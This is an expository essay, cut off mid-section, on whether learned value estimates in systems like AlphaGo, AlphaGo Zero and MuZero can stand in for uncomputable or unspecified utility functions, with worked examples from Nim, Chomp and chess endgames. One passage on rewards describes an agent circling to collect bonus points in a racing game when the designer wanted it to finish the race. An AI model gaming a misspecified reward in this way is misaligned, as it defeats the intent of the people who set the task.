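# Can learned value estimates replace a utility that cannot be computed?

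## Utility, value and three ways of being unable to compute them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a numerical signal of how well things went. The program is called the *agent*, a word that decision theorists also use for people, firms and animals. An *outcome* is a complete account of how everything turned out after the agent acted, and a *utility function* assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. If an agent could calculate the expected utility of each available action, it could simply choose the action with the highest figure. In practice it almost never can. AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on a learned estimate instead. Its developers trained that estimate on finished games, which anyone who knows the rules can score exactly. Many things people want from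 an agent have no such scoring rule, and it is unclear how much of the method works without one.

The utility numbers can look like a convenient invention, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get them from preferences. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, sets out their result in terms of gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. Suppose also that mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison never reverses it, and that the agent treats no gamble as infinitely better or worse than another. Then there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent finds gamble Q at least as good as gamble P exactly when

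E_Q[u] ≥ E_P[u].

Here E_Q[u] is the *expected utility* of Q: the utility of each outcome times its probability under Q, added up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. To use invented numbers, a dry walk without the umbrella has utility 10, a dry walk with it 8, a wet walk with it 7, and a wet walk without it 0. If the chance of rain is one in four, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.75 and leaving it at home has 7.5, so taking it is better. If the chance is one in five, the figures are 7.8 and 8, so leaving it is better. The better choice changes with the probability of rain, even though the walker's utilities stay the same.

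### Working backwards from scored endings

When several choices follow one another, the agent has to work backwards from the last one. In an invented three-move game, the agent plays A or B, the opponent replies c or d, and the agent then makes one of two last moves. Each of the eight endings has a utility for the agent between 0 and 10.

| Agent's first move | Opponent's reply | Utilities of the two endings | Worth of the position after the reply |
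|---|---|---|---|
| A | c | 9 or 2 | 9 |
| A | d | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| B | c | 5 or 4 | 5 |
| B | d | 6 or 0 | 6 |

At the last move, the agent takes the better ending, which gives the right-hand column. One move earlier, an opponent who wants the agent to do badly answers A with d and B with c, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 5. The agent should therefore open with B, even though A can lead to the best ending in the game, the 9.

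These worked-out numbers are *values*. The value of a situation is the expected utility from there on, given how the agent and everyone else will act, so it can change even when the utilities of the eight endings stay the same. Against an opponent who replies by tossing a coin, A is worth 6 (halfway between 9 and 3) and B only 5.5, so the agent should switch to A. If the opponent is hostile again but the agent tosses a coin for its own last move, the four positions in the table are worth 5.5, 2, 4.5 and 3. The opponent then picks d every time, and B drops from 5 to 3.

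Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe utility and value in terms of reward and return. The *reward* is the number an agent receives at a step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The value of a situation is its expected return. Along the best line of the invented game, the rewards are 0, 0 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first move is 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Without discounting, it is 5, the same as the utility.

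Reward and utility don't always match. An agent receives its reward, but a utility function can depend on things the agent never observes, as Abram Demski points out in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. For example, a parent may want their child to flourish long after the parent's own death, but the parent will never receive any signal about whether that happens.

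A *learned evaluation* is a trained function, usually a neural network, that estimates the value of a situation without working through the possible futures. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?* (faul sname, 2023) interprets AlphaGo's learned evaluation as an estimator of expected utility. An estimate can be wrong and still be useful. Suppose B is better than A, and a network puts A at 3.6 and B at 4.7. Both numbers are off, but the agent still chooses B. If the network puts A at 5.1 instead, the agent chooses A, which is a mistake. To train such a network, developers can compare its estimates with *exact scores*, which are the utilities of finished outcomes, calculated by a fixed rule rather than estimated. They can also train the estimate for one position on the network's own estimates for later positions, which is called *bootstrapping*.

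### Computable utility

An exact score requires a rule that some program can carry out. In Demski's formal definition, a world ω is an infinite string of ones and zeros, where each digit records whether some basic fact about the world holds. The utility function U is *computable* if there is a program that takes any world ω and any error ε > 0, prints a fraction within ε of U(ω), and halts.

Because the program halts, it reads only finitely many digits. Two worlds that agree on those digits therefore get the same printed answer, so their true utilities can differ by at most 2ε.

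A utility can be computable even if the future is endless. Suppose each day is either good (1) or bad (0), day t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, and utility is the weighted sum over all days. The days after day n can add at most 2⁻ⁿ, so a program can compute the utility to within a thousandth from the first ten days. The definition does exclude utilities that events arbitrarily far in the future can change by a large amount, such as one that depends on whether the agent ever presses a certain button.

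### Infeasible, uncomputable and unspecified

An agent might be unable to obtain a utility or a value for several different reasons. One is limited time or memory. Lopez-Wild contrasts complexity theory, which studies what a machine can solve in limited time or memory, with computability theory, which allows any finite amount of both. A quantity is *infeasible* if a program could compute it in principle, but would need more time or memory than any real machine has.

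Long games are like this. If the invented game lasted 200 moves, still with two options at each, it would have 2²⁰⁰ endings. A search can skip many of them, because once it has found one strong reply to a move it needn't look for others. Even in the best case, this pruning leaves about 2¹⁰¹ endings to score, or 2.5 × 10³⁰. A machine that scored a billion of them a second would need about 80 trillion years. Go players have far more than two options at most turns.

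A quantity is *uncomputable* if no single program can, in every case, return its value to any requested precision and stop. Faster machines and better algorithms can make an infeasible problem feasible, but they can't make an uncomputable quantity computable. Suppose each outcome is a polynomial equation, and its utility is 1 if the equation has a solution in whole numbers and 0 if it has none. This is easy to settle for many equations, but in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no single program can settle it for all of them, so this utility function is uncomputable.

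A program can still approach the answer to whether an equation has a whole-number solution. It tries whole numbers in order of size, printing 0 until it finds a solution and 1 from then on. For every equation, its guesses eventually settle on the right answer. A utility function is *limit computable* if some program can produce guesses that converge to its value in this way, with no known bound on the current error. Without that bound, we can't tell how close the current guess is, which is a serious weakness. Mathematicians searched for decades for a whole-number solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in 2019, with numbers 17 digits long. Throughout that time the program would have printed 0, which was wrong but is also what it prints for an equation with no solution.

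A utility is *unspecified* if nobody has written down a rule that gives the answer. Demski points out that if the basic description of the world is about quarks, but what matters is beauty or consciousness, then the utility function has to include detectors for beauty and consciousness. No one has written either detector. A commenter on the post who defends utility functions says that something like a utility function for human preferences clearly exists, but agrees that this doesn't mean anyone can write it out. More computing power can't solve this problem, because it doesn't determine what the program should compute. Once written down, the rule might be trivial to run, infeasible, or uncomputable.

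Any of these conditions can affect the value of an action without affecting the utility of its outcome. Another commenter illustrates this with Go. The commenter can easily determine the utility of a board by checking whether one side has won or the game is still going on. It is much harder to find a move that preserves a win in an unfinished game, even if someone reliable has told the player that a winning strategy exists. A human player can only calculate a little way ahead and guess how the resulting positions will probably turn out.

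The same commenter thinks people are generally much better at knowing which outcomes they want than at knowing how to bring them about. This is surely right for Go but less certain for beauty, since someone can like a finished painting without having a rule for scoring the next one.

### Cached valuations

Demski disputes the natural argument that utility must be computable. The argument is that an agent has to use its utility function in its calculations. If the function is a black box that can be optimised only by feeding in options and seeing what comes out, then an agent that cannot evaluate it seems to have no use for it.

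One commenter replies that this is a poor description of how people pursue goals. A general who wants to win a war cannot compute the probability of victory from everything known at headquarters, but can tell that some actions make victory more likely. A company director who wants to maximise profit notices that the company can gain Y by giving up X, consults a stored, intuitive sense of what X and Y are worth (a cached valuation), and decides. The director does not estimate the company's total future profit under every available option or consider second-order and third-order effects. On this account, people mostly choose locally, by asking which of two actions leads in the better direction, and they can do so without evaluating the utility of anything.

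Some decision theorists would see nothing irregular in this. Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that no sensible person should propose expected utility maximisation as a decision procedure. Joyce treats it as a standard that rational preferences meet. An agent meets the standard if someone who knew the agent's preferences could represent them in terms of expected utility, even if the agent calculates nothing and has no concept of utility. The director can therefore meet it by intuition alone. But meeting the standard doesn't show how the director acquired good intuitions, which a designer needs to know to build a machine that has them.

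Demski addresses this gap in his answer to the commenter. Programs such as AlphaGo have learned evaluations, which are something like the director's cached valuations. They learn these from feedback, and something has to compute the utility at some point to give that feedback. Such a program starts out not knowing what an uncertain position is worth, but it can score a fully specified outcome from the beginning. So it could still be reasonable to think that utility has to be computable, even if nobody computes it at the moment of choice. Demski's post opposes this conclusion, and he is explaining why the mistaken assumption is so easy to make.

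The reply has considerable merit, as the three-move game shows. Suppose nobody scores the endings, and the developers train the estimates only to be consistent with one another, so that each position is worth as much as its best continuation on the agent's turn and as little as its worst on the opponent's. A table with 7 in every position is consistent, because the best and worst continuations are both worth 7. A table with 2 everywhere is consistent too. Once someone scores the eight endings, only one consistent table remains, in which B is worth 5 and A is worth 3.

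It is unclear how much exact scoring the reply requires before a learned evaluation's numbers can stand in for utility. Perhaps the rule only has to work most of the time. Another commenter suggests that there may be no program that could look at every conceivable state of the world and determine who won the war, but that an agent which expects to be able to tell with very high probability can ignore the strange cases when it estimates expected utility. The director manages with less than that, because annual accounts cover only a year of the company's life and no accounts exist for the strategies the board rejected. If no person or program can supply any exact scores, it is also unclear what the learned numbers are estimates of.

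## AlphaGo: a learned evaluation trained on finished games

Chess programmers had to score unfinished games decades before AlphaGo. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes two ways to do this. The exact evaluation of a position is +1 if White can force a win, 0 if each side can force at least a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. A machine that could calculate this would need to look only one move ahead. It would evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move with the best score.

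The rules of chess determine the exact evaluation of every position, and a program could in principle compute it by working backwards from finished games, but this would take far too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that calculated one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

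Shannon's approximate evaluation uses features that a program can count directly. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. The evaluation is White's total minus Black's. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, and Black has five more legal moves. The position scores 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, slightly in White's favour. The king counts for 200, more than everything else together, so checkmate outweighs any gain of material.

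This formula does not work in the middle of an exchange. If White takes a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, even though the lead will last only one move. Shannon proposed calculating ahead until the position was quiet, applying the formula there, and working backwards from those numbers as if they were the scores of finished games.

The approximate evaluation also distinguishes between positions that the exact one scores equally. Being a queen ahead and being a pawn ahead may both be +1 on the exact scale, but a fallible player is much more likely to win with the extra queen.

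Shannon called the coefficients for pawns and mobility his own rough estimates and regarded the maxims behind the formula as generalisations from many games. The results of finished games therefore shaped the formula only through chess players' experience and Shannon's guesswork. AlphaGo's developers replaced both with a training procedure.

### Training the policy and value networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. AlphaGo used two kinds of network to reduce the search. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves. A *value network* estimates who will win, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

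The developers first trained a policy network to imitate people, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. It predicted the human's move in 57% of the positions held back for testing. They also trained a much cruder policy that was right only 24% of the time but picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network.

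This training did not depend on who won. The developers then copied the policy network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each update made all the current version's moves in a game more probable if it had won, including the bad ones, and less probable if it had lost. This is a crude way to assign credit, but over some 1.3 million games good moves appear in more wins than bad moves do. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

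The value network came last. Its target was the expected result when both players follow a fixed policy p:

v^p(s) = E[z | position s, both players follow p],

where z is +1 if the player to move goes on to win and −1 if that player loses. The developers would have preferred the value under perfect play, which is Shannon's exact evaluation. They settled for the value under their strongest policy network, as an approximation to it. A position that a perfect player would certainly win can therefore have a true target of only 0.4, if the policy network playing against itself wins from there 70% of the time.

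Each training example paired a position with the result z of one game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training reduced the average of (z − v)², the squared difference between the result and the network's estimate v. If 70% of the games from a kind of position end in wins, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The network was never given this value, but individual results are very noisy, unbiased evidence of it, and a large enough number of them is as good as knowing it.

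### One position from each game

The developers first trained the value network on complete human games, and it overfitted. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could reduce its training error by memorizing the results of individual games, which does not help it evaluate positions from new ones.

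The remedy was to generate about 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game. For each game, the program picked a random move number U, played the first U − 1 moves with the human-imitating policy, and then made one legal move at random. The stronger policy network then played both sides to the end, and the program scored the finished board. Only the position just after the random move went into the training data. After training on this set, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions.

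Both data sets held about 30 million positions, but the human set contained only 160,000 results, or one for every 184 positions. The self-play set contained a separate result for every position. The network had lacked exact scores, and the developers could get 30 million of them because a program can play a game of Go to the end and score it without human input.

Silver and colleagues compared a single estimate from the trained value network with the average result of 100 games that the stronger policy network played out from the same position. The estimate was nearly as accurate and needed 15,000 times less computation.

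### Search with estimates and playouts

AlphaGo chose its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations through thousands of short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards, taking the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus at every position. Q is the average evaluation of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.

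Suppose, with invented numbers, that move X has an average evaluation of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 and nine visits, while move Y has 0.1, 0.4 and one visit. If the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N), X scores 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 and Y scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The simulation follows Y, even though X has the higher average evaluation so far, because the search has visited Y only once and so gives it a larger bonus.

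When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives its estimate v. The crude, fast policy also plays both sides to the end of the game, which is called a *playout* or *rollout*, and the program scores the result z. The evaluation of the position is

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

with λ = 0.5 in the version that played matches. If the network's estimate is 0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, V is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. The program adds this number to the running average of every move on the path. If another simulation through the same first move then produces an estimate of 0.5 and a winning playout, its V is 0.75, and the average over the two simulations is 0.225. Playing a poor move becomes less likely as the evidence against it builds up.

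A playout gives the exact result of a game between weak players, while the value network estimates the result of a game between much stronger players and can be wrong. The developers measured how much each contributed by running a tournament with five seconds of computation per move. They rated the versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games.

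| How AlphaGo evaluated positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo with a simpler move selector |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts | 2890 | 2077 |
| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |

The full version won at least 95% of its games against the others. With the policy network, playouts alone did better than the value network alone, winning 61% of the games between the two. Without the policy network, the value network had the higher rating. So the tournament doesn't show whether learned estimates are generally better than exact scores of badly played games. With the policy network but no playouts, the value network was still good enough to overtake every earlier program, the best of which, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929. But removing exact scores from the search lowered the rating of this version of AlphaGo by about 700 points.

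The complete program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The developers trained that version's value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, rather than on games played by the policy network alone. They repeated this several times, so each new network learned from the results of better play.

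### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind took this much further in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and used no playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a position and returns both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. It starts with random weights. The program plays against itself, running a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move, and evaluates positions at the edge of the tree with v alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

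(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate towards the final result. If v is 0.6, the term is 0.16 when the player wins and 2.56 when the player loses, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, which records how often the search visited each move. The third is a small penalty on large weights θ, to limit overfitting.

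The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes, so training the network to copy the search improves it, and a better network improves the next search. But the search favors moves that lead to a higher value estimate v, and v is meaningless at the start of training, so a search guided by it is no better than a guess. The network learns to connect v with winning from z, the result of each finished game, which is the only outside information about good and bad play in the procedure.

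AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search was rated 3,055, almost level with the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

The 700-point drop in AlphaGo's rating without playouts in 2016 was therefore due to the limits of that value network, and a better one could do without them. How much each change contributed is harder to determine. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but kept the playouts, lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. This shows that playouts were unnecessary, but it doesn't isolate the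 effect of removing them, because Master also began from human games.

### Scoring a finished board, and resigning

A program can score every game only if the rules define a score for every final position, and human rules of Go don't quite do this. Two players who stop early usually agree on which stones would be captured and remove them before counting. Silver and colleagues point out that scores under the usual human rules are not well defined when a game ends before the boundaries of territory are settled. A program that passes at random early in training produces many such games.

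For training, the developers instead used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives each player one point for each of their stones and each empty point connected only to their colour. It treats every stone still on the board as alive, so nobody has to judge which stones are dead, and a player must capture a group to get credit for killing it. The developers also stopped any game after 722 moves so that every game would end. They scored the tournament games under Chinese rules, so the program was trained on a slightly different utility from the one it was tested on. The two rules nearly always agree about a game that both sides have played out properly, but the developers still had to choose a rule that worked on every board over the one people use.

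Resignation was a more serious departure from exact scoring. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned a self-play game when its own evaluations fell below a threshold, and the game went into the training data as a loss. The label z then came from the learned estimate rather than a finished board. Suppose the network initially evaluated the empty board, wrongly, as lost for Black. If Black resigned every game on the first move, every game would be labeled a loss for Black, and the network's predictions would match the training data perfectly.

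To guard against mistaken resignations, the developers disabled resignation in 10% of the games and played them to the end. They then counted the false positives, which are games that a player would have resigned but could have won, and automatically set the resignation threshold to keep their share below 5%. Each training iteration used 25,000 games, so about 2,500 served as a check. The exact scores from these games were enough to show when the estimates could replace exact scores in the others.

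### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on built-in rules of Go to list the legal moves, work out the board after each move in the search, and score finished games. Its successor AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Chess games are often drawn, so AlphaZero's network estimated the expected result, with a draw worth 0, instead of the probability of winning.

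MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses a trained network instead of the rules to look ahead during search. For a sequence of imagined moves, the network predicts what matters for planning, namely the rewards, the value and the likely good moves, without having to reconstruct the board. When MuZero makes a real move, an ordinary program still applies the real rules and eventually determines who has won. MuZero can learn to predict these results very well, including for finished boards, but it learns from results that a fixed rule has already determined.

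A system can learn to predict how a game develops by watching it, because each new position shows whether the last prediction was right. But if the system is never told who won, it has no comparable check on its estimates of who is winning.

### Why some endings need a score

The same holds in the mathematics of value. In the three-move game, a table that gave every position a value of 7 was consistent until someone scored the final positions.

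The problem isn't special to games with an opponent. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, receives no reward along the way and doesn't discount the future. The value V of a situation s should equal the expected value of the next situation s′:

V(s) = E[V(s′)].

The equation has wrong solutions. If V is the same number c everywhere, both sides are c and the equation holds. Also, if some function V satisfies the equation, so does −V, which ranks all situations in the opposite order. Estimates can therefore agree with each other perfectly and still give the worst available action the highest value.

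Scoring every ending determines the value of every earlier situation, provided that the process is certain to reach an ending. Each value is the average score of the endings the situation can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If only some endings have a score, some values remain undetermined. For example, a coin toss between a win worth 1 and an unscored ending worth x has a value of (1 + x)/2, and the equation holds for any x.

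Discounting doesn't fix the method. In an endless process with a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards, a constant value c would have to equal 0.9c, so c must be 0. Discounting leaves a single bounded solution, but that solution assigns every state a value of 0.

Bootstrapping depends on the scored endings in the same way. Suppose an invented game always runs through four situations, A, B, C and D, and then ends with a score of 1. The estimates all start at 0.3. During each game, the program updates them in order from A to D. It replaces the estimates for A, B and C with its current estimate for the next situation, and the estimate for D with the final score.

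| Games played | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, the estimates for A, B and C already match those of the situations that follow them, so only the estimate compared with the final score changes. In each later game, the score's effect reaches one situation further back. If nobody scored the ending, the estimates would still be 0.3 after a million games, and a developer would see a training error of zero.

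AlphaGo's developers instead trained the value network by comparing each position directly with the final result, which in the invented game would bring all four estimates to 1 after a single game. The advantage of bootstrapping is that if a new situation E also leads to D, one visit to E is enough to give it a good estimate, because D's estimate already reflects the results of every game that has passed through D. This approach is usually called *temporal-difference learning*, and *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) used it to train a neural network that evaluated Go positions. Its program typically tried every legal move and chose the one whose resulting position had the highest estimate. Go programs trained this way stayed at a weak amateur level, although a backgammon program trained this way in the 1990s became one of the best players in the world.

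### Rewards before the end

Many tasks have no final result to wait for. In an Atari video game, the player collects points throughout, and some tasks have no end at all. With rewards r and a discount factor γ, the consistency equation becomes

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Learned evaluations do not always need finished outcomes. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value c satisfies c = 1 + 0.9c, which gives c = 10 without scoring a final outcome. MuZero learned Atari games from the points it collected along the way and its own estimates of what would come later.

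These rewards serve the same purpose as the final result in Go, and they are just as exact, because the game's program adds points by a fixed rule, whatever the network predicts. If the network generated both the rewards and the values, it could raise them together and keep them consistent with each other. Training therefore needs exact numbers, at the end of the game or earlier, often enough to correct the estimates that depend on them.

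A reward can be computed exactly and still be the wrong one. The points in a racing game may reward a player for circling to collect bonuses when the designer wanted the player to finish the race. A value network trained on those points would then accurately estimate the wrong quantity. Go avoids this problem because winning under the rules is the whole purpose of the game.

### Is AlphaGo a utility maximiser?

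AlphaGo has a utility for finished games, an estimate of expected utility for unfinished ones, and a search that compares actions by their predicted results. This is close to the textbook picture of an agent that maximises expected utility. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing policies by their predicted consequences, and AlphaGo's search does this.

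The policy network is harder to interpret in terms of expected utility. In the post that treats the value network as an estimator of expected utility, faul sname calls the policy network an "adaptation executor", meaning that it produces the moves that are normal in a position without regard to where they lead. It is puzzling that adding such a network to a utility maximiser helps so much. In the 2016 tournament, the version with the value network and playouts but no policy network was more than 800 Elo points weaker than the full program.

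The policy network may only save time, since it ranks all the moves in one pass, while running the value network on every legal move could take up to 361 evaluations per position. faul sname favours another explanation, with little confidence, which is that the value network has small systematic errors. In a lost position, a search for the highest estimate would then prefer moves that make the network overrate the position to moves that improve the chance of winning. A policy trained on human moves would rarely suggest these misleading moves, so the search would spend less time on them.

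Commenters on the post mostly prefer the time-saving explanation, but they distinguish the value of examining a move from the value of playing it. A type of move that usually fails but occasionally wins the game is well worth examining, even though its expected result is low. Silver and colleagues offer a related explanation for their surprising finding that the human-imitating policy worked better inside the search than the stronger policy trained by reinforcement learning. This was presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger policy concentrates on a single best one.

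A direct test would be to remove the policy network and allow much more computation. One commenter guesses that a search about 40 times larger would more than make up for the loss. Another doubts it, because DeepMind would probably have tried this and reported a success. Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment. The time-saving explanation seems more likely, since all the tournament versions had five seconds per move and a program with a fixed time limit benefits from anything that directs its search. But both explanations could be true, and a network trained on finite data is bound to have some systematic errors for a search to find.

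AlphaGo also departs from the textbook, in a smaller way, when it chooses a move at the end of its search. It plays the move it has visited most often, which isn't always the one with the highest average evaluation. An agent with exact values wouldn't need this precaution, but in AlphaGo's search a move with only a few simulations can have a high average by luck, and the number of visits is less sensitive to such outliers. The match version searched for longer if the two criteria disagreed.

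None of this matters much if, as Joyce holds, utility maximisation is a standard for behaviour and not a description of the calculation. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute takes a similar view of AlphaGo. It argues that however the program computes a move, an observer can't do better than to predict that it will play whatever leads to a win. Anyone who could predict a systematic difference between AlphaGo's moves and winning moves would have found an inefficiency in the program.

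Strong play against ordinary opponents is only weak evidence that a learned value estimate can replace a utility that cannot be computed. Training fits the value network to positions from self-play, where neither side is looking for positions that the network misjudges. An opponent who looks for them may find some, as people have done with KataGo, a later open-source Go program of the same kind.

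## Nim, chess endgames and KataGo: where learned evaluations go wrong

Comparing a program's choices with perfect play is a stricter test than seeing whether it wins games. In small games, and in chess positions with few pieces, a computer can work out perfect play by calculating backwards from finished games. In Nim, a short formula gives perfect play.

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner under perfect play depends on the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the heap sizes written in binary. XOR puts a 1 in each column where an odd number of heaps have a 1, and a 0 in every other column. If the result is all zeros, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can force a win.

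| Heaps | In binary | XOR | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 011, 101, 110 | 000 | loses |
| 3, 5, 7 | 011, 101, 111 | 001 | wins |

Adding one counter to the last heap reverses the value of the position. The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, which makes an all-zero result nonzero. From any nonzero result, at least one move restores the zeros. The empty board gives all zeros, so a player who restores them on every turn eventually takes the last counter.

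Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that this kind of rule is unusually hard for neural networks to learn. Seeing only part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but seeing only part of a Nim position gives none. Suppose five heaps can hold up to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. Whatever the first four contain, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the position a loss for the player to move.

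### AlphaZero-style training on Nim

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. They then checked whether the value network gave winning positions a positive value and losing positions a negative one. They tested every position in the five-heap game and a random sample of 10,000 positions in each of the larger games.

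| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Share of positions that are wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the XOR rule. A program that called every position a win would match the network's accuracy on five heaps and, if the samples were representative, far exceed it on six or seven. So the 90% is no evidence that the network had learned the rule.

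The drop to 50% may partly reflect the training target, which is the result of games between copies of the program. If the copies play almost at random, each wins about half the time from nearly any position. An estimate close to zero is then correct for those games but does not help find the best move. *Impartial Games* describes a cycle in which weak play produces misleading results for positions, and a network trained on those results continues to play weakly.

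The policy network provides clearer evidence. With five heaps, its preferred move was right far more often than a random choice, but with seven it was hardly better than random.

The five-heap program nevertheless improved rapidly against its own earlier versions, and the six-heap program improved slowly. With seven heaps, the program's rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best result from the starting position against any opponent, and an *expert* if it plays the best move in every position that can arise. From the five-heap starting position, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. When the heap of 7 was reduced to 5, it gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses, although taking seven from that heap was the only winning move.

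Search didn't correct this mistake. The winning move received a single visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4.2 million. The value network correctly rated taking eight counters as losing, so the problem was presumably its estimate for the winning move. Search did better in a six-heap position where the four moves the policy network ranked highest all lost. The winning move received 54% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after 4.2 million. The policy network gave its first choice a lower probability here, 47%, which left more of the search for other moves.

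Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position. This roughly doubled the accuracy of the five-heap policy, although the tables were no better than the value network at predicting the winner. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy under these rules is to remove one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds.

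Zhou and Riis conclude that the main obstacle is the networks' difficulty with parity (whether a number is odd or even). This is plausible, but the modified game is easier in almost every respect, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parity. The networks were also small, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim.

One possible remedy is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. According to *NIM*, a demonstration page at Queen Mary University of London, this lets the network learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move on the XOR. A network given only the current position tends to stay close to chance.

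### Chomp and Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested the same remedy on Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. A plain AlphaZero-style program agreed with an exact solver on 61% of its moves on a 9 × 10 board and 47% on a 10 × 11 board. When the network also received earlier positions, agreement was 48% and 46%. Neither version played a perfect game in 60 attempts on either board.

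Kong and colleagues had much more success when they added a term to the training loss that raised the probability of the solver's recommended moves. Agreement rose to 95% on the smaller board and 100% on the larger one, where the program played all 60 games perfectly. But it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions produced by random play on the larger board, so it was not what Zhou and Riis call an expert, even though it looked like what they call a champion.

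In Connect Four, the plain program agreed with the solver on 79% of moves in full games and in 33 of 56 positions from random play. Training with the solver's answers raised these figures to 85% and 43 of 56, but the program still never played a perfect game. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some disagreements may not have changed the result.

All of these experiments used exact final scores. In Chomp, those scores were not enough for the program to find perfect play, but exact answers for individual moves were nearly enough. A developer who could supply those answers for every position would not need a learned evaluation.

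### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess as a whole, but *endgame tablebases* list the exact result and the best moves for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with these tablebases. It counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so choosing a slower win did not count.

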